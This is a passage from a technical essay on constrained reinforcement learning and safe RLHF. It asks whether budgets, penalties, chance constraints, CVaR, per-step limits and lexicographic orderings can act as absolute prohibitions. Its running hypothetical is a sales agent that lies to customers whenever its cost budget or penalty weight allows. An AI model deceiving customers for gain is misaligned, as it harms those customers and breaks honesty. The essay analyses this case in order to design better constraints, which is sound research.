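An algorithm may also have to learn from data which actions are risky. *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* (Chen, Zhang and Wen, 2022) shows that an algorithm that learns only from past records can't guarantee full compliance unless some policy is strictly feasible, meaning that its expected cost is below the budget. An action that causes a violation 0.3% of the time has about a 5% chance of causing none in 1,000 records, and would then look safe. With a positive budget, the algorithm can allow for such errors by aiming slightly below the limit, but a budget of zero leaves no room for this because expected cost can't be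 negative. Designers who already know which actions are violations can avoid this problem by removing those actions.

### What happens to the multiplier

A zero budget leaves no strictly feasible policy, and many proofs about CMDPs assume one. The bound of 6.4 on the sales agent's multiplier is one case of a general formula, which appears in *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (2022) and depends on how far some policy $\bar\pi$ stays below the budget:

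$$\lambda^* \;\le\; \frac{J_r(\pi^*) - J_r(\bar\pi)}{d - J_c(\bar\pi)}$$

The denominator is called the slack. Algorithms use bounds like this to cap λ during training. Chen, Zhang and Wen, for example, limit the sum of their multipliers to $8/\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is a measure of the slack. The guarantees on lost reward and excess cost in *A Provably-Efficient Model-Free Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) also depend on the slack.

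In the table, $\bar\pi$ is complete honesty, so the slack equals the budget. The table compares the sales agent's true multiplier with two bounds. The tighter bound uses the best reward within the budget, which isn't available to an algorithm at the start. The looser bound uses 1.48, the reward for lying to everyone.

| Budget | True multiplier | Bound from best reward within budget | Bound from largest reward |
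|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4 | 6.4 | 29.6 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10 | 148 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 10 | 1,480 |
| 0 | 10 or any higher number | Undefined | Undefined |

The crude bound grows without limit as the budget shrinks, although a multiplier of 10 is enough throughout.

A finite CMDP is a linear program, and a linear program that has a solution always has a zero duality gap and finite multipliers, with or without a strictly feasible policy. Peng and colleagues argue that strong duality, meaning a duality gap of zero, is "very likely to fail" when a constraint covers every response, because such constraints may have no strictly feasible policy, but this does not hold for finite CMDPs. In the sales example with a budget of zero, the dual value falls from 1.48 at λ = 0 to zero at λ = 10 and stays at zero for larger λ. The best reward without lying is also zero, so there is no gap. However, without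 a strictly feasible policy, the correct multipliers have no upper limit.

But the objective in Peng and colleagues' RePO also subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original model, equal to β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The penalty makes the objective nonlinear, so the theorem about linear programs doesn't apply.

Suppose a model has two possible responses, one safe and one unsafe, with equal rewards. The original model gives each half the time, the unsafe response costs 1, and β is 1. At weight λ, the best policy gives the unsafe response with probability

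$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\lambda}}.$$

The probability of the unsafe response is 0.67% at λ = 5 and 0.0045% at λ = 10, but no finite λ reduces it to zero. As the probability approaches zero, the divergence added per unit of probability removed grows without limit.

The duality gap is still zero here, because the dual value approaches the constrained value as λ grows. The gap is zero whenever the model can assign any probabilities to a finite set of responses. Peng and colleagues are right that the usual proof doesn't cover their problem. No finite multiplier solves this example, even though there is no duality gap, so an algorithm that kept raising λ until the last violation disappeared would never stop.

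### How large a penalty must be

Without the divergence term, a fixed penalty can have the same effect as a zero budget. Any weight above 10 stops the sales agent from lying. At exactly 10, the agent does equally well whether or not it lies to type A customers. With a budget of 0.05, by contrast, no weight made the best policy score higher than all others.

Massiani and colleagues prove a general version of this for systems that change over time. They penalize the agent by $p$ for entering a failure state and show that, when $p$ exceeds some finite threshold $p^*$, every optimal policy avoids failure whenever failure is avoidable and earns as much reward as any safe policy can.

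The proof compares safe states with states from which failure is inevitable. Suppose that an agent in such a state will fail within $T$ steps and can earn at most $R$ per step until then. The most it can expect, $V$, satisfies

$$V \;\le\; R\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma} \;-\; \gamma^{T}p.$$

Raising $p$ lowers the right-hand side without limit but doesn't affect policies that never fail. Once $p$ is large enough, every action that leads out of the safe states is worse than staying in them. Raising it further does no harm, because the agent never incurs the penalty.

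The theorem assumes deterministic dynamics, bounded rewards and a limit $T$ on how long the agent can delay a failure once it has become inevitable. The necessary penalty can grow exponentially with $T$, because discounting shrinks a distant penalty. With a discount factor of 0.9, a penalty that arrives 50 steps later counts for about half a percent of its size.

In one of their examples, a robot on a shelf loses reward while it stays away from the far end and gains reward while falling. With the settings from their plots, a penalty of about 4.4 keeps the robot on the shelf if the fall lasts one unit of time. If the fall lasts five units, the formula gives a penalty of about 295.

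The threshold also depends on how the designers write the reward. In another example, a simulated satellite must not crash or drift out of radio range. Any positive penalty was enough when the satellite earned reward only for reaching its target orbit. The threshold was about 111 when it earned reward for being near the target height at any speed, and about 136 when it lost reward for moving fast and for using its thruster.

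Massiani and colleagues caution that a very large penalty can make learning harder, for instance by discouraging exploration. Their proof also assumes an exact solution, and they leave open whether a finite penalty is enough when a neural network represents the policy.

The penalty λ must be even larger when an act only risks a violation. Suppose an act gains 10 and has a 0.001 probability of causing a violation. The expected penalty is 0.001λ, so the agent avoids the act only if λ is above 10,000. If the risk is one in a million, λ must be above 10 million. In any one finite problem with a safe policy, some finite λ is large enough. But no single λ works for every problem, because an act that gains 10 is worth taking to the agent whenever its risk is below 10/λ.

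A designer who doesn't know these ratios can still limit the chance of a violation. Suppose every run that contains a violation loses λ. The best policy under this penalty must score at least as well as the best violation-free policy, so

$$\Pr(\text{violation}) \;\le\; \frac{\text{best reward without limits} - \text{best reward without violations}}{\lambda}.$$

For the sales agent, the numerator is 1.48. A weight of 20 guarantees that the probability of lying is at most 7.4%, and a weight of 1,480 guarantees at most 0.1%. The agent stops lying once the weight passes 10, but the designer can't infer that from the two rewards alone.

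*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) proves bounds of this kind for tasks with many steps. The agent tracks its cost so far and receives a penalty only on runs whose total cost exceeds a limit. If the penalty is infinite, the optimal policy never exceeds the limit. A finite penalty makes the policy optimal for a chance-constrained problem, which caps the probability of exceeding the limit at some level α. α shrinks towards zero as the penalty grows, but it also depends on the rewards available in the problem, so the same penalty may give a different α in a new task.

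### Penalties in language models

RePO's penalty on unsafe responses can in theory grow without limit, but Peng and colleagues capped its weight λ at 15 for Alpaca-7B and 80 for Llama3.2-3B to keep training under control. They also divide the training signal from each unsafe response by 1 + λ. At λ = 15, before other scaling factors, helpfulness makes up one sixteenth of that signal and harm the rest, so even in training, harm has only a finite weight relative to helpfulness.

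Pandit and colleagues penalise the average cost only when it is over budget, and they fix the penalty's weight at 20 from the start. Their method, Certifiable Safe RLHF, also replaces Safe RLHF's cost model with a classifier that gives each response a score between 0 and 1. The classifier was trained on responses that people had labelled safe or unsafe.

They prove that a weight of at least $R_{\max}/\varepsilon$ keeps the average cost within $\varepsilon$ of the budget, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. The proof assumes that rewards are never negative; if they range from $-R_{\max}$ to $R_{\max}$, the weight must be twice as large. If rewards run from 0 to 10, a weight of 20 guarantees only that the average cost exceeds the budget by at most 0.5, which is half the classifier's range. So the theorem gives little assurance at the weight they used, which they chose by trying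 several values.

The experimental results are better than the guarantee. On JailbreakBench, a set of 200 prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, human evaluators judged 8.5% of the new model's responses unsafe, compared with 43% for Safe RLHF. Pandit and colleagues also trained models with only one of the two changes and used WildGuard, a separate safety classifier, to score all the responses.

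| Cost model | Weight on cost | Safe, by human judges | Safe and helpful, by human judges | Safe, by WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adjusted during training | 57.0% | 47.0% | 53.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 67.5% | 62.5% | 63.5% |
| New classifier | Adjusted during training | 71.0% | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| New classifier | Fixed penalty | 91.5% | 85.5% | 93.5% |

The fixed penalty alone raised the share of safe responses by 10.5 percentage points and the new classifier alone by 14, but together they raised it by 34.5. A penalty evidently works much better when the cost model classifies harm accurately. The benchmark may favour the new classifier somewhat, because Pandit and colleagues based 200 of their dataset's prompts on JailbreakBench.

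When the penalty weight λ varied between 3 and 10, many responses to jailbreak prompts remained unsafe. With λ fixed at 30, the cost model rated every response safe, but many responses became much less helpful. The theorem that larger penalties do no harm doesn't apply here, because it concerns an exact solution in a world where the agent can avoid the penalty entirely. A language model's cost scores are noisy estimates, and even a safe response gets a small positive score.

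The budget may be another reason. The paper lists it as −0.4 or −0.5, although the classifier's scores cannot be negative. If these values are literal, the average score is always over budget, so the penalty never switches off and the method maximises an ordinary weighted sum. Raising the weight would then keep trading helpfulness for lower cost, as happened at a weight of 30. The minus sign may be a convention, since the paper elsewhere treats 0.5 as the boundary between safe and unsafe. But a budget of 0.4 or 0.5 would be far from zero and would permit some unsafe responses however large the weight.

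### When the stakes change

Suppose the sales firm sets a penalty weight of 20 per lie. No lie to its present customers gains more than 10, so the agent is as honest as it would be with a budget of zero, and testing on those customers could not distinguish the two agents. The firm then starts selling to a new type of customer, with whom a lie gains 50. The penalised agent lies to all of them because the gain exceeds the penalty, while the agent with a zero budget still lies to none. The penalty had worked like a prohibition only because no earlier lie gained enough to outweigh it.

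The designers could cap the reward so that no act gained more than 10. This would be enough if every lie were certain to count as a violation, but not for acts that only risk a violation, because the cap doesn't limit how small the risk can be. An agent with a weight of 20 would accept a 10% chance of a violation for a gain of 3, because the expected penalty would be only 2.

When the risk is very small, though, the penalty may be more sensible. A zero budget forbids an act with a one-in-a-billion chance of a violation, however much good the act would do. Philosophers disagree about whether an absolute prohibition also rules out every act that has even a tiny chance of breaking it.

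An infinite weight, like the one in Nozick's footnote, would keep the prohibition in force however high the stakes, but it fails in the same way as a zero budget when every policy carries some risk. If every conversation has a 0.001 chance of a false statement, an agent that makes only accidental errors and an agent that lies to everyone both score minus infinity.

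## Do constraints on risk or on every step come closer to a prohibition?

When every policy carries some risk of a violation, no policy meets a budget of zero, so designers have to allow some violations. They can limit the chance of a bad run, the average cost of the worst runs, the cost of each step or the total cost of every run, instead of the average cost over all runs.

The choice matters for the two policies that average 5 lies per 100 customers. The scattered policy lies to each customer with probability 5%, and the all-or-nothing policy lies to everyone on 5% of days.

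| Limit | Scattered policy | All-or-nothing policy |
|---|---|---|
| At most 5 lies a day on average | Meets it (5) | Meets it (5) |
| At most a 5% chance of any lie that day | Breaks it (99.4%) | Meets it (5%) |
| At most 10 lies on average over the worst 5% of days | Meets it (9.9) | Breaks it (100) |
| At most a 5% chance of a lie to each customer | Meets it (5%) | Meets it (5%) |
| Never more than 5 lies a day | Breaks it on 38% of days | Breaks it on 5% of days |

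### Chance constraints

A chance constraint caps the probability that a run's total cost $C$ exceeds a level $\ell$:

$$\Pr(C > \ell) \le \delta$$

With $\ell = 0$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the sales agent may lie on at most one day in twenty. This looks more like a prohibition than a budget does, because most days must be free of lies. But once the agent has lied, the constraint gives it no reason to stop for the rest of that day, because the day already counts as a failure however many more lies it tells.

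Suppose the agent meets its 100 customers one after another and remembers whether it has lied that day. If it is going to lie at all, it should start early, while it has many customers left, and with a type A customer, since that lie gains the most. The best policy is to start lying if the first or second customer is type A, or in about half of the cases where the first type A customer comes third, and then to lie to every remaining customer. On all other days it tells the truth. This policy gains 7.8 a day, compared with 32 under a budget of five lies a day. The agent still averages almost five lies a day, mostly to type C customers, where a lie gains only 1.

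Jiang and colleagues replace constraints with reward penalties, and their penalty for chance constraints creates the same incentive. Every run that exceeds the limit loses the same total amount, no matter how early it does so or by how much. Another version of the penalty grows with each further unit of cost, so an agent that has exceeded the limit still has a reason to stop.

Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, warn that standard chance-constrained policies "invite constraint violations" when unsafe runs score well on the objective. Their simulated delivery robot had to reach its target safely at least 60% of the time while using little energy. The standard policy sometimes gave up on the delivery to save energy, and otherwise took a long but safe route. Their alternative ignores the energy used on failed runs, so the robot gains nothing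 by giving up. Average energy use on successful runs fell from 21.8 to 19.7. For the sales agent, the equivalent would be to ignore all profit from any day on which it lied. Lying would then earn nothing, but an agent that had lied by accident would still have no reason to be honest for the rest of the day.

This flaw matters less when the first violation ends the run, as a serious crash does. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) note that many safety requirements in robotics naturally take the form of a cap on the chance of a collision. They show that a suitable limit on expected cost can guarantee such a cap, but that the two are not equivalent. Wachi and colleagues explain that engineers often use the expected-cost limit anyway, because chance constraints are hard to solve directly. For the sales agent, limiting expected lies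 to 0.05 a day guarantees the 5% cap by Markov's inequality, but the agent then gains only 0.5 a day instead of 7.8.

Mestres and colleagues work with the chance constraint itself. Each update stays as close as possible to the direction that improves reward fastest while keeping the predicted violation under control. If the first policy is safe, then with high probability any excess over the constraint's limit during training stays below a bound that depends on the bias in the estimates and on a sampling error that shrinks as the algorithm collects more runs. They trained policies in simulation and used them without further training on a humanoid robot and on a small drone, which flew between waypoints without collisions. They acknowledge that some of the theorem's assumptions did not hold in these experiments.

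### Learning from rare violations

A tight chance constraint is hard to learn from experience. If only 2% of runs may exceed the limit, a batch of 100 runs from a policy at the cap contains about two examples of what to avoid. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, get around this with a bound that uses every run. They first called their method Value-at-Risk CPO and now call it Canary. (The value at risk is the cost level that only a given share of runs exceed.) For a total cost with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, where $\mu$ is below the limit, Cantelli's inequality gives:

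$$\Pr(C \ge \ell) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + (\ell-\mu)^2}$$

The right-hand side is at most $\delta$ when

$$\ell - \mu \;\ge\; \sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\delta}-1}.$$

For a cap of 2%, the mean must be at least seven standard deviations below the limit. The algorithm estimates the mean and standard deviation from the whole batch, then updates the policy much as CPO does.

The bound is cautious because it has to hold for every possible distribution of costs. The scattered policy tells an average of 5 lies a day, with a standard deviation of about 2.2, and it tells more than ten on only 1.1% of days. But if the cap on the probability of exceeding the limit is 5%, the bound requires the limit to be 9.5 lies above the mean, so the policy would fail with a limit of ten.

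Tangri and Calliess tested Canary on three simulated tasks with a cap of 2%. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot ran on a limited battery. In PointGoal, another robot steered around hazards, and in IcyLake, an agent crossed a frozen lake with icy tiles. They trained each method 30 times per task. CPO here directly constrains the chance of exceeding the limit, and CVaR-CPO constrains the average cost of the worst runs.

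| Task | Method | Chance of exceeding the limit | Trained agents within the cap | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| | CPO | 3.0% | 0% | 203 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| PointGoal | Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| | CPO | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| IcyLake | Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |
| | CPO | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |

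Canary kept within the cap most reliably, but it earned the least of these three methods on every task. On EcoAnt, an unconstrained agent earned 1,321. Canary's safety also comes partly from its loose bound. On EcoAnt and PointGoal, every trained agent broke the Cantelli condition, but most still stayed under 2% because the condition is much stricter than the cap.

### High confidence about an average

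A probability can also describe how sure the designers are that a model meets its limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* presents a version of Safe RLHF, called HC-RLHF, with this guarantee:

$$\Pr\big(\mathbb{E}_{x,y}[C(y,x)] \le \tau\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

The inner average is over prompts and responses, as in Safe RLHF. The outer probability is over the random draw of training and testing data. With $\delta = 0.1$, the procedure has at most a 10% chance of returning a model whose average cost exceeds the limit, which does not mean that 90% of the model's responses are safe.

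The method sets some prompts aside and trains a model on the rest under a deliberately pessimistic constraint, which adds a multiple of the costs' standard deviation to their average. It then runs the model on the prompts it set aside and calculates an upper confidence bound on the average cost. If the bound is within the limit, the method returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the designers can go back to an earlier model.

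A model can pass this test and still give many harmful responses. With 4,000 test prompts, the Llama model that Liu and colleagues called optimal would pass the test with a limit of zero, because the 90% upper bound on its average cost would be about −0.24. But if its costs followed a bell curve, roughly half of its responses would be unsafe.

In 30 trials with $\delta = 0.1$, HC-RLHF never returned a model over the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, there would be only about a 4% chance of seeing no failures in 30 trials, so the result supports the guarantee. In a separate test of five limits, with one training run each, HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. GPT-4 compared the two methods' responses to 100 new prompts and judged HC-RLHF's response less harmful in 46% of cases and more harmful in 29%.

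The limit is less meaningful than in Safe RLHF, because HC-RLHF's cost model learned only from comparisons between responses, without the labels "safe" and "unsafe". Adding the same constant to every cost leaves the comparisons unchanged, so training doesn't tie a cost of zero to the boundary between safe and unsafe. The guarantee also assumes that users send the same mix of prompts as in training.

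### The average of the worst runs

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst runs, for instance the worst 5%. For a share $\alpha$ of runs, the constraint is:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C) = \min_{\eta}\left(\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-\eta,\,0)\big]\right) \le d$$

The best $\eta$ is the lowest cost among the worst runs, and the second term adds the average amount by which their costs exceed $\eta$. For the scattered policy, the worst 5% of days have at least nine lies each and average 9.9.

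This limit is stricter than a chance constraint with the same numbers. If the worst 5% of runs have an average cost of at most 10, no more than 5% of runs can have a cost above 10. The limit also gives the agent a reason to stop lying during a bad run, since each further lie raises the average cost of the worst runs.

The agent has no such reason on the other days. An agent following the scattered policy could tell nine lies on every day when it now tells fewer, and the average over the worst 5% would stay at 9.9. An agent that tells exactly ten lies every day also meets a limit of ten. So a limit on the worst runs protects people against disasters but permits a steady amount of wrongdoing.

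Kim and Oh (2022), in *TRC*, limit CVaR, the average cost of the worst outcomes, instead of the average cost of all outcomes. They assume that total cost is normally distributed, which makes CVaR easy to calculate. For the worst 5% of outcomes, it is the mean plus 2.06 standard deviations. They report that their method achieved 1.93 times the performance of earlier methods and met the constraints in every experiment, including one with a real wheeled robot.

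The bell curve is fairly accurate for the scattered policy, where it gives 9.5 instead of 9.9. For the all-or-nothing policy it gives 50, half the true figure of 100, so it is least accurate for the kind of policy the constraint is supposed to exclude. Tangri and Calliess found larger errors in the chance of exceeding a limit. A bell curve understated that chance by a factor of about 30,000 on PointGoal and two million on EcoAnt.

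### Limits on every step

A limit can apply separately to each step:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[c(s_t,a_t)\right] \le w_t \qquad \text{for every step } t$$

A per-step limit rules out the agent that tells the truth for 51 steps and lies forever after. But the limit still averages over the situations that might arise at step $t$. The sales agent's best policy under a budget of 0.05 lies to every type A customer, and it also meets a per-step limit of 5%. The designers could instead limit the chance of a lie in every state. Each type of customer would then hear lies at most 5% of the time, and the agent's gain would fall from 32 to 7.4 per 100 customers.

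Wachi and colleagues also describe a stricter form, which researchers use for planetary exploration and medical treatment:

$$\Pr\big(c(s_t,a_t) \le w\big) = 1 \qquad \text{for every step } t$$

Here the size of each cost matters. Suppose a white lie has a cost of 0.01 and a fraud has a cost of 100. A limit of $w = 1$ rules out fraud, however much reward it would bring and however honest the agent has been, but allows any number of white lies. For acts whose cost is above the limit, this is as strict as a budget of zero, and designers can use a budget to limit smaller wrongs. If every policy carries some risk of an act above the limit, no policy is feasible, as with a budget of zero.

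Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, developed an early general method for per-step limits, SCPO. It limits the expected value of the highest cost in a run:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_t\, c(s_t,a_t)\right] \le w$$

The algorithm tracks the highest cost so far. When a step's cost is higher, the algorithm records the difference, and otherwise it records zero. The recorded values add up to the highest cost, so an update like CPO's can keep their expected sum within the limit.

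If every lie costs 1, the highest cost is 1 on any day with a lie and 0 on any other day. Its expected value is therefore the probability of at least one lie in a day, so SCPO's limit becomes a chance constraint. The all-or-nothing policy meets a limit of 0.05, and after the first lie of the day, further lies don't raise the highest cost.

Zhao and colleagues tested SCPO on simulated robots that had to reach a goal without entering hazards or hitting pillars. With a limit of zero, SCPO brought costs close to zero, while CPO, a primal-dual method and several others did not. They attribute the difference to SCPO limiting the highest cost instead of the sum. But when no cost is negative, a limit of zero on either quantity allows the same policies. The experiments therefore show that SCPO is better at learning to avoid violations, even though its constraint forbids no more than a limit of zero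 on the sum would. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are "valid only in expectation", so violations remain possible after release. They add that no algorithm can guarantee safety at every step of training without prior knowledge of how the environment behaves.

### A total that no run may exceed

An almost-sure limit on accumulated cost applies to every run that can happen. McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study the version that must also hold at every moment along the way:

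$$\Pr\left(\sum_{k=0}^{t} c(s_k,a_k) \le B \;\text{ for every } t\right) = 1$$

They give the example of a car, which cannot run on an empty tank even if its expected fuel level is above zero. Refuelling counts as a negative cost, so a car could run out of fuel halfway along a route whose final total is within the limit. If no cost is negative, the total never falls, so a limit on the final total also holds at every step.

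With $B = 5$, the sales agent never tells more than five lies in a day, and it can't offset a bad day with good ones. But most days bring well over five customers of types A and B, so a high-reward policy uses nearly all five lies on them. It tells almost as many lies, and gains almost as much, as it would if only the daily average were limited to five. Whether the agent lies to a particular customer also depends on how many lies it has already told that day.

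McMahan and Zhu solve such problems by adding the accumulated cost to the state. At each step the agent may choose only actions that are certain to keep the total within $B$, but otherwise the problem is an ordinary, unconstrained Markov decision process. Unlike an agent with a limit on average cost, this agent never needs to randomise. Whenever a policy would randomise between actions, the agent can take the one with the highest expected reward and stay within the limit.

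The agent needs to remember the costs it has incurred, or it must either be too cautious or risk exceeding the limit. McMahan and Zhu also prove that the best policy under an expected-cost limit or a chance constraint can exceed an almost-sure limit by any amount. Setting a smaller budget for those methods does not reliably fix this, because the resulting policy may earn far less reward than it could. The best reward can also jump when the limit changes slightly. For example, if the designers lower $B$ from 5 to 4.99, the agent can tell one fewer lie.

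### Computational difficulty

McMahan and Zhu prove that CMDPs with almost-sure limits are in general much harder to solve than ordinary CMDPs, which linear programming solves efficiently. The problem is NP-complete even with one state, two actions and no chance events, because it contains the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Each step offers one item, whose value is the reward and whose weight is the cost. With two such limits, even finding a policy that meets both is NP-hard.

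The difficulty comes from costs of many different sizes. If every lie costs 1 and the limit is 5, the agent only has to remember a number from 0 to 5, and the problem is easy. McMahan and Zhu's method is fast whenever the costs can be written with few digits.

Approximation helps with the harder cases. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, gives an efficient algorithm for near-optimal policies that never randomise, whether the limit applies to expected cost or must hold almost surely. McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, gives the first efficient approximation for chance constraints. The resulting policy achieves at least as much reward as the best feasible one but may exceed the limit by a small amount that the designers choose.

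Whether this small excess matters for a prohibition depends on what the limit measures. If every lie has a cost of 1, a total cost of at most 5.5 still means at most five lies. But a 5% cap on the chance of a lie could become 5.1%, which permits lies that the original cap ruled out.

### Forbidden sequences of actions

Some wrongs consist of several acts that would each be harmless alone. A seller may offer one customer a discount and charge another full price, but offering a customer a discount and then charging that same customer full price breaks a promise. A cost function that depends only on the current act would miss the broken promise.

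In *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Quint, Xu and colleagues (2019) define a violation as any sequence in a forbidden set, $C \subset (S \times A \times S)^*$, where each element records a state, an action and the next state. A finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states, reads the agent's steps one at a time and enters a marked state when it recognises a forbidden sequence. One of their constraints forbids a game-playing agent to move left, right, left and right in succession, because this makes no progress. The agent observes the automaton's state, so it can tell when it has completed part of a forbidden sequence.

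In the Safety Gym tests, the automaton tracked how close the robot was to a hazard. Adding the automaton's state to the agent's observations reduced violations at the end of training in 9 of 12 environments, compared with the same primal-dual method without it. In the simplest task, it reduced violations from 93% to 43% of the unconstrained agent's level, but also lowered reward from 92% to 75% of that agent's level.

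Both agents had an expected-cost budget of 25. The automaton specified what counted as a violation, but the budget still determined how many the agent could commit. When the limit is zero, Quint and colleagues block violations at run time by replacing any action that would complete a forbidden sequence with the agent's next-best permitted action.

### Ranking safety above reward

A lexicographic ordering ranks policies as a dictionary ranks words, by the first letter and then by the second. Expected cost comes first, and reward only breaks ties. A policy $\pi$ ranks above $\pi'$ if

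$$J_c(\pi) < J_c(\pi'), \quad\text{or}\quad J_c(\pi) = J_c(\pi') \;\text{ and }\; J_r(\pi) > J_r(\pi').$$

Under the lexicographic ordering, a sales agent that can avoid lying tells everyone the truth, as it would with a budget of zero. When some risk of lying is unavoidable, a budget of zero rules out every policy, but the lexicographic ordering still ranks a careful agent above one that lies to everyone.

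The drawback is that no reward can justify even the smallest increase in risk. If the agent could lower its error rate from 0.001 to 0.000999 by checking every sentence for an hour, it would have to do so, no matter how many customers it lost.

Practical methods avoid this extreme by relaxing the ordering. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LexiSafe*, describe safety as a "non-negotiable priority" and train a policy from recorded data in two phases. The first phase minimises expected cost. The second maximises reward, using a multiplier to keep expected cost at or below a budget $\kappa$. Another version ranks several costs, so that a self-driving car would put avoiding collisions first, traffic rules second and comfort last. Yang and colleagues report fewer violations and better task performance than with other methods that learn from recorded data.

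But the second phase is an ordinary CMDP. With $\kappa = 0.05$, the sales agent would learn complete honesty in the first phase and could then go back to five lies per 100 customers in the second. Putting safety first therefore has a lasting effect only if the second phase must keep expected cost at its minimum. Even then, the agent's first aim is to minimize violations, the kind of goal that Nozick contrasted with a side constraint.

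## Whose violations does the cost count, and at what time?

Every constraint discussed so far, from a budget on average cost to a lexicographic ordering, takes the cost function as given. But the choice of cost function determines whether the agent is responsible only for its own violations or for everyone's. Adding up the costs over time determines whether it may commit one violation now to avoid several later.

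### Costs on states and costs on actions

Suppose a human colleague of the sales agent is about to lie to three customers. The agent can prevent this by falsely telling a fourth customer that the colleague wants to see him, which will keep the colleague busy all afternoon. The designers could put a cost of 1 on every customer who ends up with a false belief, no matter who told the lie, which is a cost on states. Or they could put a cost of 1 on every lie the agent tells, which is a cost on actions.

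| | Agent lies to one customer | Agent stays honest |
|---|---|---|
| Cost on states (anyone's lies) | 1 | 3 |
| Cost on actions (the agent's lies) | 1 | 0 |

The agent has to lie when the cost is on states and the budget is 1, but it has to stay honest when the cost is on actions and the budget is 0. The two cost functions rank the options in opposite orders, so tightening the budget pushes the agent towards the lie under the first and away from it under the second.

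A cost on states counts harm that the agent merely allows, as well as harm it causes. That is suitable for keeping a chemical plant from overheating. But if the cost is applied to lies, it also counts other people's lies that the agent could have prevented, which gives the agent the goal of minimising violations that Nozick contrasted with a side constraint.

Hammerton (2016), in *Patient-Relativity in Morality*, explains the difference with a definition from Derek Parfit. An agent-relative rule gives different agents different aims, and an agent-neutral rule gives everyone the same aim. "Do not kill" is agent-relative, because Alfred has to prevent only killings by Alfred, and Sita only killings by Sita. "Minimise killing" is agent-neutral. If $\ell_j$ is the number of lies that agent $j$ tells at a given step, the corresponding cost functions for agent $i$ are

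$$c^{\text{neutral}} = \sum_j \ell_j \qquad\text{and}\qquad c_i^{\text{relative}} = \ell_i.$$

A cost on the agent's own lies gives the agent no reason to help the colleague's customers, even if an honest warning would be enough. Few deontologists are that indifferent. In *Why deontologists should reject agent-relative value and embrace agent-relative accountability*, Schuessler (2020) argues that everyone has reason to promote other people's truthfulness, "just not at any cost", and especially not by lying. In his model, each person manages a moral account of only their own acts, whereas consequentialists all manage one shared account.

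Designers could imitate this by constraining the agent's own lies and adding a reward for each lie it prevents. With a budget of zero, the agent would warn the customers honestly if the reward made it worthwhile. With a positive budget, it might tell some of its permitted lies to keep the colleague away from the customers.

### One broken promise now, or three later

Counting only the agent's own acts leaves open how to treat acts at different times. Suppose the sales agent has promised one customer a large delivery today and three others a small delivery each at step 10. Then a supplier fails, and the agent can't get more stock. The remaining stock will fill either today's order or all three later ones. The promises are equally important, and each broken promise has a cost of 1.

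Without discounting, breaking today's promise costs 1 and keeping it costs 3. Under a budget of 2, an agent that never randomises has to break today's promise, and one that randomises has to break it at least half the time. Under a budget of 1, both have to break it every time. These budgets therefore require the act that a time-relative side constraint forbids, whereas the earlier budget of five lies per 100 customers only permitted violations.

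A discount factor of 0.9 makes it feasible to keep today's promise, because a breach at step 10 then counts as $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35, and the three breaches together cost about 1.05. The table shows how this depends on the discount factor and on when the later deliveries are due. Breaking today's promise costs 1 in every row.

| Discount factor | Later deliveries due | Cost of keeping today's promise | Within a budget of 2? |
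|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any step | 3 | No |
| 0.99 | Step 10 | 2.71 | No |
| 0.9 | Step 3 | 2.19 | No |
| 0.9 | Step 10 | 1.05 | Yes |
| 0.9 | Step 20 | 0.36 | Yes |

With a discount factor of 0.9, three breaches at step 11 have a lower total discounted cost than one breach at step 0, and so do 194 breaches at step 50. The discounted cost also depends on the length of a step. If the designers halve the step length but keep the same discount factor, the later deliveries move from step 10 to step 20 and their cost falls from 1.05 to 0.36, even though the promises are the same.

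A CMDP discounts every cost from the start of the run, so a breach at step 10 still counts as only 0.35 when the agent reaches that step. Discounting therefore does not make the constraint time-relative. It makes keeping today's promise feasible, but breaking it remains feasible too.

Hammerton describes a similar case. Alfred has promised Marvin a report by tonight and five other colleagues equally important work by tomorrow. He can keep either the one promise or the five. Some people think he should break his promise to Marvin because that wrongs fewer people, and because the order in which promises fall due doesn't matter morally. Others reply that he would be using Marvin as a means to keep his other promises. They add that it would be self-centred to break a promise for the sake of his own record if he wouldn't break one to stop other people from breaking theirs.

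Neither argument supports discounting. If the order doesn't matter, a promise due at step 10 should count in full. If the present promise has priority, it has that priority whether the others fall due in three steps or in twenty.

It may also matter whom the agent wrongs. If Alfred owes all six promises to Marvin, Hammerton expects many people to favour breaking the first, since Marvin would be better off. A single count of breaches would be the same if Alfred owed the promises to different people. The designers of the sales agent could give each customer a separate cost function and budget, but with four customers and a budget of zero for each, no policy would be feasible.

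### The paradox of deontology

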